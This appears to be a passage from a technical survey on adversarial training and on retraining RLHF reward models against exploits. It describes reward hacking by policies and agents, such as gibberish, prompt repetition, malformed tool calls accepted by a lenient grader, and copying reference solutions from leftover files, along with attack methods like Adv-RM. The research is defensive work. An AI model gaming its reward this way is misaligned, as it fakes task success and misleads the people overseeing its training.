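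Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending of the loss with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is locally linear. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse. They also produced a collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Catastrophic overfitting therefore doesn't require a large network with spare capacity for memorizing images.

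Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints every few dozen batches and found this sequence:

1. For about 20 epochs, FGSM training works and the network becomes more robust.
2. Over 200 to 300 batches, the FGSM and PGD directions drift apart, and the cosine between them falls from 0.79 to 0.32.
3. Robust accuracy collapses within about 75 batches.
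4. FGSM no longer produces harmful perturbations, so the network in effect trains on clean images. Its clean accuracy rises from 73% to 80%.

A collapse in robustness barely shows in the training loss. Pan moved the parameters in a straight line from a still-robust running average to those of the collapsed network. Along the way, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77%. Minimizing the loss therefore did little to push the network back toward the robust average.

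He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that a network trained on one-step attacks learns to recognize information carried by the perturbation itself. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly likens the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network learns to associate with a particular output. Recognition cannot be the whole explanation, because one-step training also weakens the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations made on a one-step-trained network fooled other networks less often than perturbations made on an ordinary one. Recognition alone should not reduce how often the perturbations fool other networks.

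| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| What the network overfits to | Training images and their labels | The training attack |
| Speed | Gradual, over many epochs | Sudden, often within one epoch |
| Accuracy under the training attack, new images | Falls | Rises |
| Accuracy under PGD, training images | Keeps rising | Falls to near zero |
| Test that reveals it | Held-out inputs | Held-out attack |

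The fourth row shows the clearest difference between robust and catastrophic overfitting. A network with robust overfitting still resists PGD on its training images, while a network with catastrophic overfitting does not resist it on any images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) draws the same distinction and shows that catastrophic overfitting also occurs with a one-step attack other than FGSM.

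### Fixes for catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel value up or down by exactly the limit, so the network trains on almost no smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing PGD to use only such extreme perturbations. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety was unnecessary. They argued that random starts work by making perturbations shorter on average, which keeps FGSM's linear estimate of the loss more accurate. Plain FGSM with a smaller step and no randomness did about as well as FGSM with random starts (45.4% and 45.6%, both with early stopping). Random starts stopped working when the limit rose from 9/255 to 10/255.

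Their fix, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a perturbation limit of 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. It did not prevent robust overfitting, since training for more than 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images.

Another approach is to detect the collapse and respond. After each epoch, Wong and colleagues tested the network on one training batch attacked with five PGD steps, and they stopped training when accuracy dropped suddenly. With this check, a plain FGSM run ended with 38.9% robust accuracy. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead proposes switching to PGD training for 20 batches whenever a similar check detects a drop. Later methods choose better starting points for the attack, vary its step size, or penalize the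 network when its outputs on clean and attacked images differ. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) keep the attack unchanged and replace the training loss with an upper bound on that loss, which smooths the loss around each image.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods under the same settings, including weight averaging, softened labels and a checkpoint chosen by PGD accuracy on validation images. The results show that a fix's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step method, NuAT, reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.5% for PGD training, and took less than half as long to train. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, NuAT reached only 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD training.

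Pan's method returns the network to its running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. All four CIFAR-10 runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed. The reset failed with plain FGSM training because the running average drifted along with the network. Validation with a 10-step PGD attack can also miss failures. In one collapsed run, validation accuracy under that attack stayed high after the network had lost its robustness to stronger attacks.

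### Gradient masking

That run is an example of gradient masking. Damaging perturbations exist, but the network's gradients no longer point an attacker to them, so the attack fails and the network appears robust. After the collapse Pan tracked, accuracy under a 3-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while a 10-step attack broke the network.

Tramèr and colleagues found gradient masking in an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, that Kurakin and others had trained against a one-step attack. The same attack caused an error rate of only 26.6%. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised it to 64.8%. Perturbations made on a different network, Inception v4, caused an error rate of 36.3% without using the target's gradients. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so a direct attack that does worse than a transferred one is a strong sign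 of masking.

Masking is also visible in Pan and Yao's results for a method called ELLE. Over three CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy averaged 50.7% under 10-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. These figures imply that every run stayed above 45% under PGD while at least one fell below 20% under AutoAttack. A developer who tested only with PGD would have had no reason to suspect the bad run.

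An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Evaluators can distinguish between these by using more steps, random starts, transferred perturbations and attacks that do not use gradients. Masking a reward model's gradients would not protect it, because a policy doesn't need them. But a policy's search can also fail. For example, a policy that almost never writes an exploit by chance may never receive the reward that would reinforce exploits. So a reward model that wasn't exploited during one round of policy training may still be easy to exploit.

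### Training on stored adversarial examples

A retraining loop for reward models usually stores exploits found against an earlier model. The closest procedure for classifiers is to attack a network once, add the resulting examples to its training data and retrain it.

*A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning* (2017) tested this kind of defence on MNIST. The new classifier correctly classified 95% of test images that a strong attack had altered to make the old one misclassify them, but its accuracy was low when the attack was run again on the new classifier. Repeated training against FGSM later improved robustness to FGSM considerably, which suggests that the problem was outdated training examples rather than a limit on what the network could learn.

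Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, found a similar result with a breast cancer image classifier. After retraining, the classifier resisted 90% of the stored adversarial examples, but they could still produce new ones without much difficulty. They described the defence as an endless cycle of attack and retraining. This evidence is weaker because they retrained only the final layers and gave no success rate for the new attacks.

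The result is unsurprising. Each stored example marks a direction in which the old network was weak. Retraining corrects the network there, but the next attack searches for the weaknesses that remain. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) adds that smoothing the loss in a few directions can make it sharper in others. If so, retraining would create some of the weaknesses that the next attack finds.

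Tramèr and colleagues found a better use for examples made on other models. Their ensemble adversarial training alternates between perturbations made on the network being trained and perturbations made on fixed, already trained networks. Developers can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance, and the network being trained cannot weaken those networks' perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss surface. The table gives percentage error rates for Inception v3 on ImageNet. The last column gives the highest error rate among attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

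| Training | Clean images | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| One-step attacks on the current network | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| The same, plus two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| The same, plus three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Training on perturbations from two fixed networks reduced the error on transferred attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%, so robustness generalized to attacks made on unfamiliar networks. Adding a third fixed network reduced the error by only another 0.6 points and made the trained network much weaker against direct one-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from generating attacks on networks other than the one being trained, and that greater variety added little. Stronger direct attacks, whether multi-step or one-step with a random start,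 succeeded about as often as they did after ordinary one-step training.

Attacks on a retrained reward model are closer to direct attacks, because the policy trains against the finished model and gets a score for every response. Tramèr and colleagues warned that an attacker who can query a classifier for its confidence can estimate its gradients and attack it almost directly. Retraining on stored exploits may protect a reward model well against a fixed collection of bad responses from other language models, but much less against a policy that adapts to its scores.

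But the comparison has limits, because many exploits are crude. Once a reward model has learned to penalize missing punctuation, the next policy cannot exploit that weakness again with a slightly different change.

### Transfer between types of perturbation

All the attacks so far stay within the same kind of limit. A harder test changes the kind of perturbation, and robustness to one kind need not carry over to another. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to that amount. The ℓ2 norm of these changes, the square root of their summed squares, can reach 1.74, over three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 128/255. But that ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a single value by 128/255, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, so neither set of perturbations contains the other. An ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute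 changes, allows large changes only to a few values. Rotating or shifting an image breaks all three limits without changing what it shows.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Robustness to one type did not always improve robustness to another and sometimes reduced it. The results also depended on perturbation size, so a comparison at a single size can be misleading.

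In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained one CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks and another against rotations and shifts. The first correctly classified about 71% of images under ℓ∞ attacks but only 9% when the attacker could rotate and shift them. The second correctly classified about 83% under rotations and shifts but 0% under ℓ∞ attacks.

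Training on both types removed most of this weakness. When Tramèr and Boneh trained on whichever attack caused the higher loss for each image, accuracy was about 70% under ℓ∞ attacks, 75% under rotations and shifts, and 66% when the attacker could choose the more damaging of the two. The combined network was less robust to each attack than a network trained on that attack alone, and training took more computation because every image needed both attacks. Combining ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks worked less well on MNIST, where accuracy against the worst of the three was about 50%. Tramèr and Boneh attributed this partly to gradient masking.

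Training on several types of attack helps most when the later attack is one of those types. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over earlier defences, but every network did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. Judging networks by their worst result is severe, since the strongest versions of some attacks may be unrealistic, but averages can hide large gaps even under a single limit. In a 2017 competition described by Tramèr and colleagues, the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy across the submitted attacks but only 11.8% against some.

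Resistance to one type of exploit may transfer to other types better than resistance to one type of image perturbation does. Rotation and invisible noise have little in common, so training a network to resist one does almost nothing to help it resist the other. Missing punctuation and random text both make a response worse in ways that a pretrained language model can recognize, so a reward model might learn to penalize both from examples of only one. The image experiments give no way to predict whether it would.

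## Reward models retrained on the policy's new outputs

In an ordinary retraining loop, policy training exposes the reward model's weaknesses without anyone designing attacks, because anything that raises the score becomes more common in the policy's outputs and appears in the next batch of comparisons. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this loop and found that later reward models were harder for newly trained policies to exploit. This is evidence against pure memorization, but because the new policies all searched in much the same way, it is weak evidence about exploits that such a search would miss.

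### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

The simulation used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of 52,000 instructions for studying RLHF without human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled every comparison and graded the results. Each round added 1,000 comparisons, and a policy then trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most settings ran with eight random seeds, and one ran with four.

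The instructions for comparisons, policy training and evaluation came from separate parts of the dataset, so memorized comparisons could not help a reward model in the evaluation. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, so a KL of 200, far more than best-of-n sampling normally produces, reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points.

Beyond a KL of about 200, the gold score of policies trained against the first reward model collapsed and fell below zero. In the fourth round, when each policy restarted from the original model, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed from round to round. For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every setting.

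Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on policy training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions of scores. They rescaled both models' scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average of k(p, p′) + average of k(g, g′) − 2 · average of k(p, g)

Here p and p′ are the reward model's scores for two different responses, g and g′ are gold scores for two different responses, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. The MMD is zero if the reward model's scores and the gold scores have the same distribution.

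The discrepancy was small while the policy's outputs resembled those the reward model had trained on. At high KL, it rose again in every round, and fastest in the first. The reward model seems to be accurate near its training data and unreliable beyond it, with retraining pushing the unreliable region further out. However, the MMD is a lenient measure because it doesn't account for which response received which score, so it would show no discrepancy for a reward model that gave the right set of scores to the wrong responses.

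### A new attacker in every round

When each policy restarts from the original model and trains for the same number of steps, each round also tests the reward model against a new attacker. The later policies kept a higher gold score at the same KL. If retraining had taught the reward model only to recognize its stored responses, a new policy should have found other exploits about as quickly as the first policy did.

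The reward models also did not get worse with more rounds, unlike an adversarially trained classifier, which eventually gets worse with more epochs. But four rounds is a short test, particularly because each reward model started afresh.

The attackers shared a starting model, a training algorithm and a pool of instructions, so they probably drifted towards similar exploits each time. A reward model could resist them by learning the few types of exploit that this kind of policy tends to find. Wolf and colleagues did not try separately designed exploits, such as responses with random text in the middle, or a different kind of attacker. Their experiment therefore includes a narrow fresh attacker test and no held-out attack test.

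### More comparisons or newer ones

Of the three ways to build each round's training set, pooling all comparisons worked best, especially at KLs between 50 and 200. Sampling an equal share from each round, which kept the total constant, did slightly better than using only the newest data.

But by the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others, and more data improves a reward model even without pooling. The table lists the conditions that help separate the effect of pooling from the effect of dataset size. In all of them, the policy restarts from the original model.

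| Reward model | Comparisons | Source of the responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | Original model | Gold score collapses at high KL |
| Fourth round, newest data only | 1,000 | Third-round policy | Large improvement, no collapse |
| Fourth round, equal sample | 1,000 | Original model and three later policies | Slightly better than newest only |
| Fourth round, pooled | 4,000 | Original model and three later policies | Best |
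| Control that the study lacks | 4,000 | Original model only | Unknown |

Both fourth-round reward models with 1,000 comparisons did far better than the first-round one, so newer outputs help even when the dataset does not grow. The pooled and sampled sets contain the same mix of sources, so the further advantage of pooling comes from having more comparisons.

The simulation lacks the control in the last row, so it cannot show whether four rounds of retraining work better than collecting 4,000 comparisons at the start. This matters because the first reward model had only half the data that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. The setups differ, but some of the apparent gain in robustness may come from reward models that were still learning basic preferences.

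Pooling added new responses but no new instructions. To check whether repeating instructions did any harm, Wolf and colleagues also drew samples in which each instruction appeared exactly once. These samples were only slightly better, mainly at KLs between 100 and 250.

### Merging reward models from different rounds

Training on pooled data takes more compute each round, so Wolf and colleagues tried to keep what earlier reward models had learned by combining the models instead. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' parameters to make a single network.

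With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging either the scores or the parameters of old and new models did no better than using the newest model alone. One likely reason is that averaging retains the older models' errors. Suppose four reward models, on a common scale, each give a good response 2 points. The first gives an exploit 7 points, and the three later models each give it 1. The exploit averages 2.5 points, so it still beats the good response, even though the three later models score it lower.

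Taking the minimum would give this exploit only 1 point. But the minimum also penalizes a good response whenever a single model underrates it, and small reward models probably do that often. With 160-million-parameter models, both the average score and the minimum improved substantially and came close to pooled data by the fourth round. Parameter averaging had worked better in earlier research such as WARM, but those reward models had trained on more similar data, whereas each of these had trained on the outputs of a different policy.

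### Policies that have already overoptimized

A better reward model does not necessarily repair a policy that has learned to exploit the old one. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the policy in each round: the original model, the last round's policy, and a point between the last round's starting point and its final policy. In parameters, the third option is

start of round k = (1 − η) · start of round k−1 + η · policy from round k−1

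where η is a number between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 means continuing from the last policy.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same method of sampling comparisons, restarted policies improved in every round. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

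Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. After long optimization, a policy produces much the same kind of response every time, so a new reward model has few alternatives to reinforce. Restarting the policy avoids this problem but discards its earlier training, which limits how far it can improve.

Low variety may also make the next reward model's training data less useful. In the simulation, both responses in a comparison came from the same policy. If that policy uses an exploit in nearly every response, both responses usually contain it, and its effect on the two scores cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model then learns almost nothing about the exploit from the comparison, even if the judge would prefer a response without it. Comparing the new policy's responses with an older policy's should avoid this, although the simulation did not test it.

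### Whether retraining converges

In principle the loop could settle down. Wolf and colleagues relate it to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later face. Let D(φ) be the distribution of outputs from a policy trained against a reward model with parameters φ. The reward model is performatively stable if

φ = the parameters that minimize the average loss on D(φ)

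In that case, if developers trained a policy against the reward model, collected comparisons on the policy's outputs and retrained the reward model, they would get the same reward model back.

A theorem from this field guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under three conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and small changes in the model must cause only small changes in the data. Policy training generally breaks the last condition. If long and short answers score almost equally, a slight change in the reward model can switch the policy from one to the other. Retraining might then alternate between two exploits indefinitely, although this did not happen in four rounds.

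Convergence would also be weaker than robustness. A stable reward model is as accurate as it can be on the outputs of policies trained against it in the usual way, but it may still fail on other outputs.

### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Developers' reports cover much larger models and real human judgments, but they seldom separate the effects of retraining from those of other simultaneous changes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to doing so. It describes early work at Anthropic with policies and reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, in which crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two responses at each turn.

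Bai and colleagues measured how long a policy could train before its reward model became misleading. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher. Larger reward models were more robust to this training.

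The second reward model reveals errors that the first learned from its own half of the comparisons, including errors from memorization. It does not reveal errors that both models share, and the two had the same architecture, pretraining and crowdworkers. The gap between their scores is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of overoptimization. The experiment used data from before the weekly updates, so it measures the problem that retraining was supposed to solve, not how well retraining solved it.

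Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a shortage of comparisons between very good responses. For about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their latest policies, pooled the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week. Because policy training reduces the variety of responses, they deployed several versions at once, which also let them pair responses from different policies in one comparison.

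They then ran an experiment much like the control that Wolf and colleagues' simulation lacks. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model, and another on the same number split equally among the initial model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model, so comparisons of newer outputs were more useful than an equal number of comparisons of old ones.

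Two other differences could have contributed. Bai and colleagues suspected that the quality of their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the newer labels better too. The two policies also trained on partly different prompts, since each policy's prompts came from its own set of comparisons. A better policy is also only indirect evidence about the reward model, which nobody attacked separately.

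Even after retraining, the reward model overestimated how often crowdworkers would prefer the final policies. Much of the discrepancy arose because the predictions were based on existing conversations that differed from the ones crowdworkers had in the test. Scoring the test conversations themselves brought the predictions closer to the crowdworkers' preferences but left a gap, which may have arisen because the policies exploited the reward model.

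### Errors in the judge's labels

Some exploits survive retraining because the labels reward them. Earlier in the Anthropic project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped. In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a thoughtful answer to a difficult request. This made it hard for a policy to score higher than it would with a blanket refusal. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

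*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) claims more broadly that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them. This is a hypothesis from a survey, and the simulated reward models moved towards the gold model instead. But the gold model is correct by definition in that simulation, so that judge cannot have blind spots. With human judges, the claim is plausible for errors that people fail to notice.

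One of the Anthropic tests shows what such an error can look like. The researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work, one an admission of ignorance and the other fluent and detailed but subtly wrong. Their reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models had trained only on responses written by language models, and they conclude that the models were not adversarially robust. This is a single example, and these reward models had not trained on the weekly data. But a crowdworker who did not check the facts might have made the same choice, and retraining would then have reinforced the error.

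### The five versions of Llama 2-Chat

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight models, describes a similar loop on a larger scale. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train successive reward models and five versions of the chat model. Meta said it did this because a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on outputs from a policy it was not trained on. Each comparison paired responses from two different model variants, which should reduce exploits that appear in both responses.

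To check for overoptimization, Meta's researchers also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and the researchers suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. The check was not very independent, since the main reward models had also trained partly on public preference data. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2-Chat still beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, but its win rate was lower than with Meta's own reward models. The gap could come from mild overoptimization or from a difference in the judges' preferences.

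The lack of divergence may also be due to light optimization. Until the fourth version, Meta trained its policies only by sampling several responses, keeping the highest-scoring one and fine-tuning on it. Even choosing the best of 100 responses gives a KL of only about 3.6, whereas the first reward model in the AlpacaFarm simulation collapsed at about 200. KL values from such different models are only roughly comparable, but the difference is very large.

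Between versions, Meta changed the amount of data, the prompts and the method of policy training along with the reward model. *Llama 2* does not report the parallel series of policies trained against a frozen reward model that would be needed to isolate the effect of retraining, or the attacks on the new reward models that would be needed to learn whether they resisted exploits in general. Developers have little commercial reason to run such experiments, because they know the frozen version is likely to be worse.

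In the report, the third version was trained only on samples from the second, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this. Those samples trained the policy, not the reward model, but keeping data from earlier rounds helped, as it did with pooled comparisons.

### Repairing a grader during a training run

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe repairing a learned grader during training. They trained a 27-billion-parameter language model as an agent on coding, terminal and office tasks. The reward for office tasks, such as those involving email and calendars, combined automatic checks with a larger language model's judgments. This grading was too lenient about malformed tool calls, which are requests to other software that the system cannot read. At step 93, one attempt received the full reward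 of 1.0 although the system had rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. Two steps later, rejections affected every office-task attempt in the training data and 94.3% of all turns. The agent could no longer do its work, and the reward collapsed.

The repairs took three attempts:

1. After the collapse at step 97, they went back to step 70 and deducted 0.1 for each format error. Performance degraded again at step 146.
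2. They went back to step 130, halved the permitted response length and cut the maximum number of turns from 150 to 50. The reward collapsed again at step 187.
3. They went back to step 170 and ended any attempt with zero reward at its first malformed call. Training then stayed stable through step 270, the last step they report for this stage.

After the first repair, an otherwise perfect attempt with three malformed calls would still have kept a reward of 0.7. Zhang and colleagues also required evidence from the tools' outputs before giving credit for a completed task. The last repair kept the earlier ones in place, so the sequence does not show which changes were necessary. Each time, the team returned to a checkpoint from before the failure instead of trying to retrain the damaged policy, which fits the finding that overoptimized policies are hard to recover.

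These repairs closed off one exploit with fixed rules and did not retrain the grader. The stable run that followed shows that the agent stopped using that exploit, but it does not show that the grader became harder to fool. The same project had a different exploit in a coding environment, where 42.84% of the successful attempts in one early run had recovered the reference solution from files left on the system. The reward there came from software tests, so changing the grader would not have helped, and Zhang and colleagues removed the files.

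## Reward models retrained on exploits found by an attacker

Ordinary policy training finds exploits as a side effect. Developers can also train a language model as an attacker to look for exploits, add those it finds to the reward model's training data, and retrain the reward model. Experiments show that the retrained reward model resists the attacker whose exploits it was trained on, and that ordinary policies can train against it for longer before their quality falls. The evidence that it resists other exploits is much weaker. In one experiment that listed the exploits found before and after retraining, policies learned to exploit the retrained reward model too.

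### How Adv-RM finds exploits

The attacker that Bukharin and colleagues trained, in a method they call Adv-RM, starts as an ordinary chat model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning rewards it for text that the target reward model, R₁, overrates compared with a second reward model, R₂. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a response y to a prompt x, the attacker earns

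R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

and a lower reward otherwise. T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt, and λ is between 8 and 12.

Suppose λ is 10. A good response that both models score at 1 gives the attacker a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, while a response that R₁ scores at 1 and R₂ at −2 gives it 21. The attacker gains most by finding text that R₂ scores very low and R₁ scores above average. The unequal weighting and the threshold T(x) both matter. In a simulation with a gold reward model, 93% of attacks met a strict standard of success, which required a gold score near the bottom of the range for ordinary responses. Giving the two models equal weight cut this to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

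One round of Adv-RM has five steps:

1. Train the attacker and save the responses it writes along the way.
2. Keep a response only if R₁ scores it above T(x) and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. If the ordinary values followed a bell curve, about one in 40 would pass the second condition.
3. Pair each remaining response with an ordinary one that R₁ scores above average, and label the ordinary one as better.
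4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch for one epoch.
5. Attack the new reward model, and start another round if the attack succeeds.

Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the compute that RLHF needs. Normally, training the reward model takes 32 GPU hours and training the policy takes 192, for a total of 224. Each round adds 192 GPU hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

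### Exploits in three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if a judge preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower. The table gives success rates for three kinds of judge, and an example of what the attacker found.

| Target reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B | Example of an exploit |
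|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

The choice of judge matters most for Llama-Nemotron, where human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks and Llama 3 confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that exploits may fool language-model judges too. Llama 3 and Llama-Nemotron belong to the same model family, so they may share a weakness. A developer who relied on Llama 3 to label the exploits would have discarded most of them.

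Ordinary policy training finds exploits much less efficiently. Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies for three times as long as it took to reach the best quality, and human annotators judged only 18% to 24% of the resulting attacks successful. In the simulation, many of these policies' responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

The exploits were also specific to each reward model. Attacks transferred weakly to or from the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. In the simulation, R₁ and R₂ differed only in the random order of their training data, yet the attacker could reliably find responses that one scored high and the other scored low. A reward model trained again from scratch might therefore give low scores to many of the old exploits even without them in its training data. Testing it on the stored exploits would reveal little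 about the effect of retraining, so the new attack in step 5 is necessary.

### When the attack stops working

After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Passing this fresh test against the attacker suggests that the reward model learned something more general about the kind of text this attacker produces, rather than only memorizing earlier exploits.

That lesson may still be narrow. The attacker looks for disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any response that both overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If developers retrain both models on the same exploits, the two will disagree less often. The attack could then fail even if many errors remain, because both models share them.

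The attacker also begins each search from fluent text, which other attackers don't have to do. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) scrambled an attacker's words with a fixed substitution before the reward model saw them, then trained the attacker on the resulting scores. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, scored all 800 of the attacker's gibberish responses above a GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random gibberish scored very low, so a test without a search would have missed the problem. That reward model had not been trained with Adv-RM. Adv-RM's exploits can also include gibberish, but in the middle of readable text, so training on them may not protect a reward model against responses that are entirely gibberish.

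Ordinary policy training gives better evidence of general improvement, because it does not use a second reward model or seek disagreement. With human preference data, policies trained against the Adv-RM reward model stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional reward model. In the simulation, the best quality a policy reached improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later.

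Some of this benefit may not require an attacker. RRM, a method that takes less compute, adds training comparisons between a response to the prompt and a random response to some other prompt. Bukharin and colleagues found RRM to be a strong competitor to Adv-RM, although policy training was clearly more stable with Adv-RM. The attacker's exploits therefore seem to help more than just showing the reward model more kinds of bad text would.

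### Too many exploits

Bukharin and colleagues also varied the number of exploits in the simulation and found that about 1,000 gave the best final policy, while adding more made the policy worse. They suggest that the exploits are not very diverse, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits.

Of the Adv-RM results, this one most resembles robust overfitting, but the experiments measured only the final policy's quality. They did not measure how often the reward model was wrong about the stored exploits or about new ones from the same attacker. Each reward model was also trained for only one pass over its data, which leaves little opportunity to memorize individual responses.

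Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause. When Bukharin and colleagues checked attacks on training prompts, the gold model agreed in 99% of cases that the exploit was worse than the ordinary response. The small-loss explanation of robust overfitting predicts harm from correctly labelled, easy pairs, but there are simpler possibilities. As exploits take up a larger share of the data, the reward model may learn relatively less from comparisons between two reasonable responses, which a policy needs in order to improve. The reward model could also learn too broad a rule. For example, if gibberish is always the rejected response, the model might start to penalize unusual but correct technical notation.

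An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the number of exploits fixed and varying how many kinds there are. If quality recovers with more kinds, the problem was that the exploits were too similar. Otherwise, the share of exploits in the data is the more likely cause.

### Training on the exploits alone

A related experiment in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) shows that a reward model can do badly when its latest training data consists entirely of exploits. The paper's method, REFORM, finds both good responses that the reward model underrates and bad responses that it overrates, without using reinforcement learning. To write an underrated good response, REFORM takes a well-behaved language model's five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks one based on both its fluency and how much it lowers the reward model's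 score. To write an overrated bad response, it uses a language model trained on flipped preferences and favors tokens that raise the score.

REFORM starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, on the theory that these influence it most. It keeps only the variants of these pairs that reverse the reward model's ranking and adds them to the original data. On a dataset of 42,537 comparisons about helpful and harmless behaviour, this added 4,253 pairs.

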